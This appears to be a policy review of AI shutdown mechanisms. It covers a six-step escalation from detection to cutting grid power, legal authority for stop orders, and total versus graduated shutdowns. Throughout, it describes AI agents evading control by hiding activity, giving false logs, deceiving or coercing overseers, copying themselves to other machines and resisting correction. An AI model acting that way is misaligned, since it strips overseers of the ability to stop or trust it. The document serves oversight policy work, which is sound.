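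None of the laws in force covers the servers on which an AI system runs, the processors or the electricity supply. If software controls fail, a government might expect to cut the power instead. Colgan and colleagues treat this as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
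| 2. Disconnect the system and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to cut the connection | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
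| 6. Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The earlier steps can fail because the developer won't act, because it can't, because the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or because people can't agree in time that they have lost control. If each of these failures had an independent 10% chance, all four would coincide once in 10,000 cases. Colgan and colleagues argue that the failures are not independent. A capable system could falsify its monitoring data and deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise stop it, so an adversarial system would try to cause all four at once.

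Their main scenario is less extreme. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs. The developer can't shut it down because the licence gives the developer no control over the firm's copy.

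In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles, but in this scenario they probably wouldn't. The realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, which takes time. The authorities would also have to find the building where the model is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites.

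The AI Kill Switch Act might not help much here. The bill would not cover the mid-sized firm if the firm earns less than $500 million from its system. It would probably cover the developer, but an order to the developer would not stop the firm's copy. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

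They describe a problem without offering a solution, and they limit their study to the United States. They also concede that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, in which case cutting the power is unlikely to work even if officials act quickly. For the cases in between, data centre operators could agree in advance on whom they will obey and how to verify an order. That would make the fourth step faster and the last two less necessary.

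Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, along with emergency powers over the infrastructure. His incident data suggest that agents need this duty most, since the technical means of stopping them were usually missing.

### Who may order a stop, and on what grounds

The US government had no law designed for stopping an AI system when it issued its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, so it used export controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this use plausible but unsettled. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Officials had already used letters like the one Anthropic received, which skip the usual public notice and comment, to block sales of advanced chips to China.

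It's less clear what Anthropic was exporting. The model's weights best fit the definition of technology, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer sends a request. A control on the weights would mainly have excluded foreign employees, possibly including people needed to fix the fault. Some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology.

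But that would justify barring foreigners from everything else the model does only if the company's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute. Export controls had not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of software on American servers. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to such remote access.

Rozenshtein is more worried about the process. He calls the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts", issued while Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. The administration denied a political motive, and none of this proves one. But without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the order was justified or vindictive.

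Anthropic, the affected company, does not oppose such a power in principle. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, based on an outside assessment and with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure.

Lieu's bill would supply some of these: a defined incident, consultation, a report to Congress and judicial review. It does not require an outside assessment before an order, and the department that issues the order also hears the first appeal. The bill might not have applied in June, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak through what was probably structured testing, and nobody has shown that it caused deaths or large losses. Officials could still use export controls when the new law did not apply, unless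 Congress also limited the use of those controls for this purpose.

Authority can also be spread too widely. A presidential order signed in June 2026, a week before the government acted against Anthropic, gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a leader. According to Perez, none of the five was involved in that action. The government can also apply informal pressure. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, although no law required it to. Such requests are fast, but they leave no formal order for a court to review.

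Tiers could reduce the conflict between acting quickly and preventing abuse. A law could let an official suspend particular accounts or one capability immediately, for a few days, on published grounds. A total shutdown lasting longer than that would need a judge's approval and evidence from an independent laboratory. An official with a political motive could then do only limited damage before someone else examined the case. If the danger were real, the short restriction would give the laboratory time to test the model.

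### The argument between total and graduated stops

Supporters of an emergency shutdown think the basic capability is missing. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems if they malfunction or escape human control. The bill's other supporters include the campaign group ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The bill also contains a graduated framework, so support for a reliable total shutdown is compatible with support for milder steps.

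The main argument for going straight to a total shutdown is that a system out of control may use whatever access a partial measure leaves it. For example, an agent that loses email access may send messages through a web browser. Trying partial measures one at a time also gives the agent more time to act. If an agent copies itself to a new server every hour and the operator spends an hour on each of three partial measures, three more copies will exist by the time of the total shutdown, perhaps on machines the operator can't reach.

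A simple stop is also easier to test. Five measures that an operator can switch on or off separately give 32 combinations, and a fault might appear in only one of them. If the operator always applies the measures in the same sequence, there are only six states to test, including normal service. According to Axios, Salesforce says its product's kill order holds even if an agent tries to evade it. A customer can check this more easily if the order is meant to end all activity than if it is meant to remove only some permissions.

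But a total shutdown may not stop the whole system. As the scenario of the mid-sized firm shows, switching off the developer's servers can leave a dangerous copy running elsewhere while cutting off every legitimate customer. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has attacked air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. A switch that depended on those passwords would not work.

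One reason to keep a shutdown proportionate is that people depend on the service. Both SB 1047 and Lieu's bill mention the risk that a shutdown poses to critical infrastructure, and Lieu's also mentions moving essential work to a backup. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that people will use a milder tool sooner, a law that provides only for total shutdown may leave a moderately harmful system running for longer.

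The incident record supports milder measures for most of the harms seen so far. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop among 1,213 incidents. In 2022 a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. But past incidents mostly involved systems with little autonomy, such as image generators, and OpenAI's agents regained internet access within days of a partial stop in July 2026.

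Operators and regulators can use the same series of restrictions for both kinds of danger if they start at different steps. For a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, they can first divert medical questions and wait to see whether complaints fall. For an agent that conceals its actions or copies itself, they should first cut off its ability to act, then shut down every copy they can reach. Staff may not know at first which kind of danger they face, so the starting step has to depend on signs they can recognise quickly, such as an unexplained administrator account.
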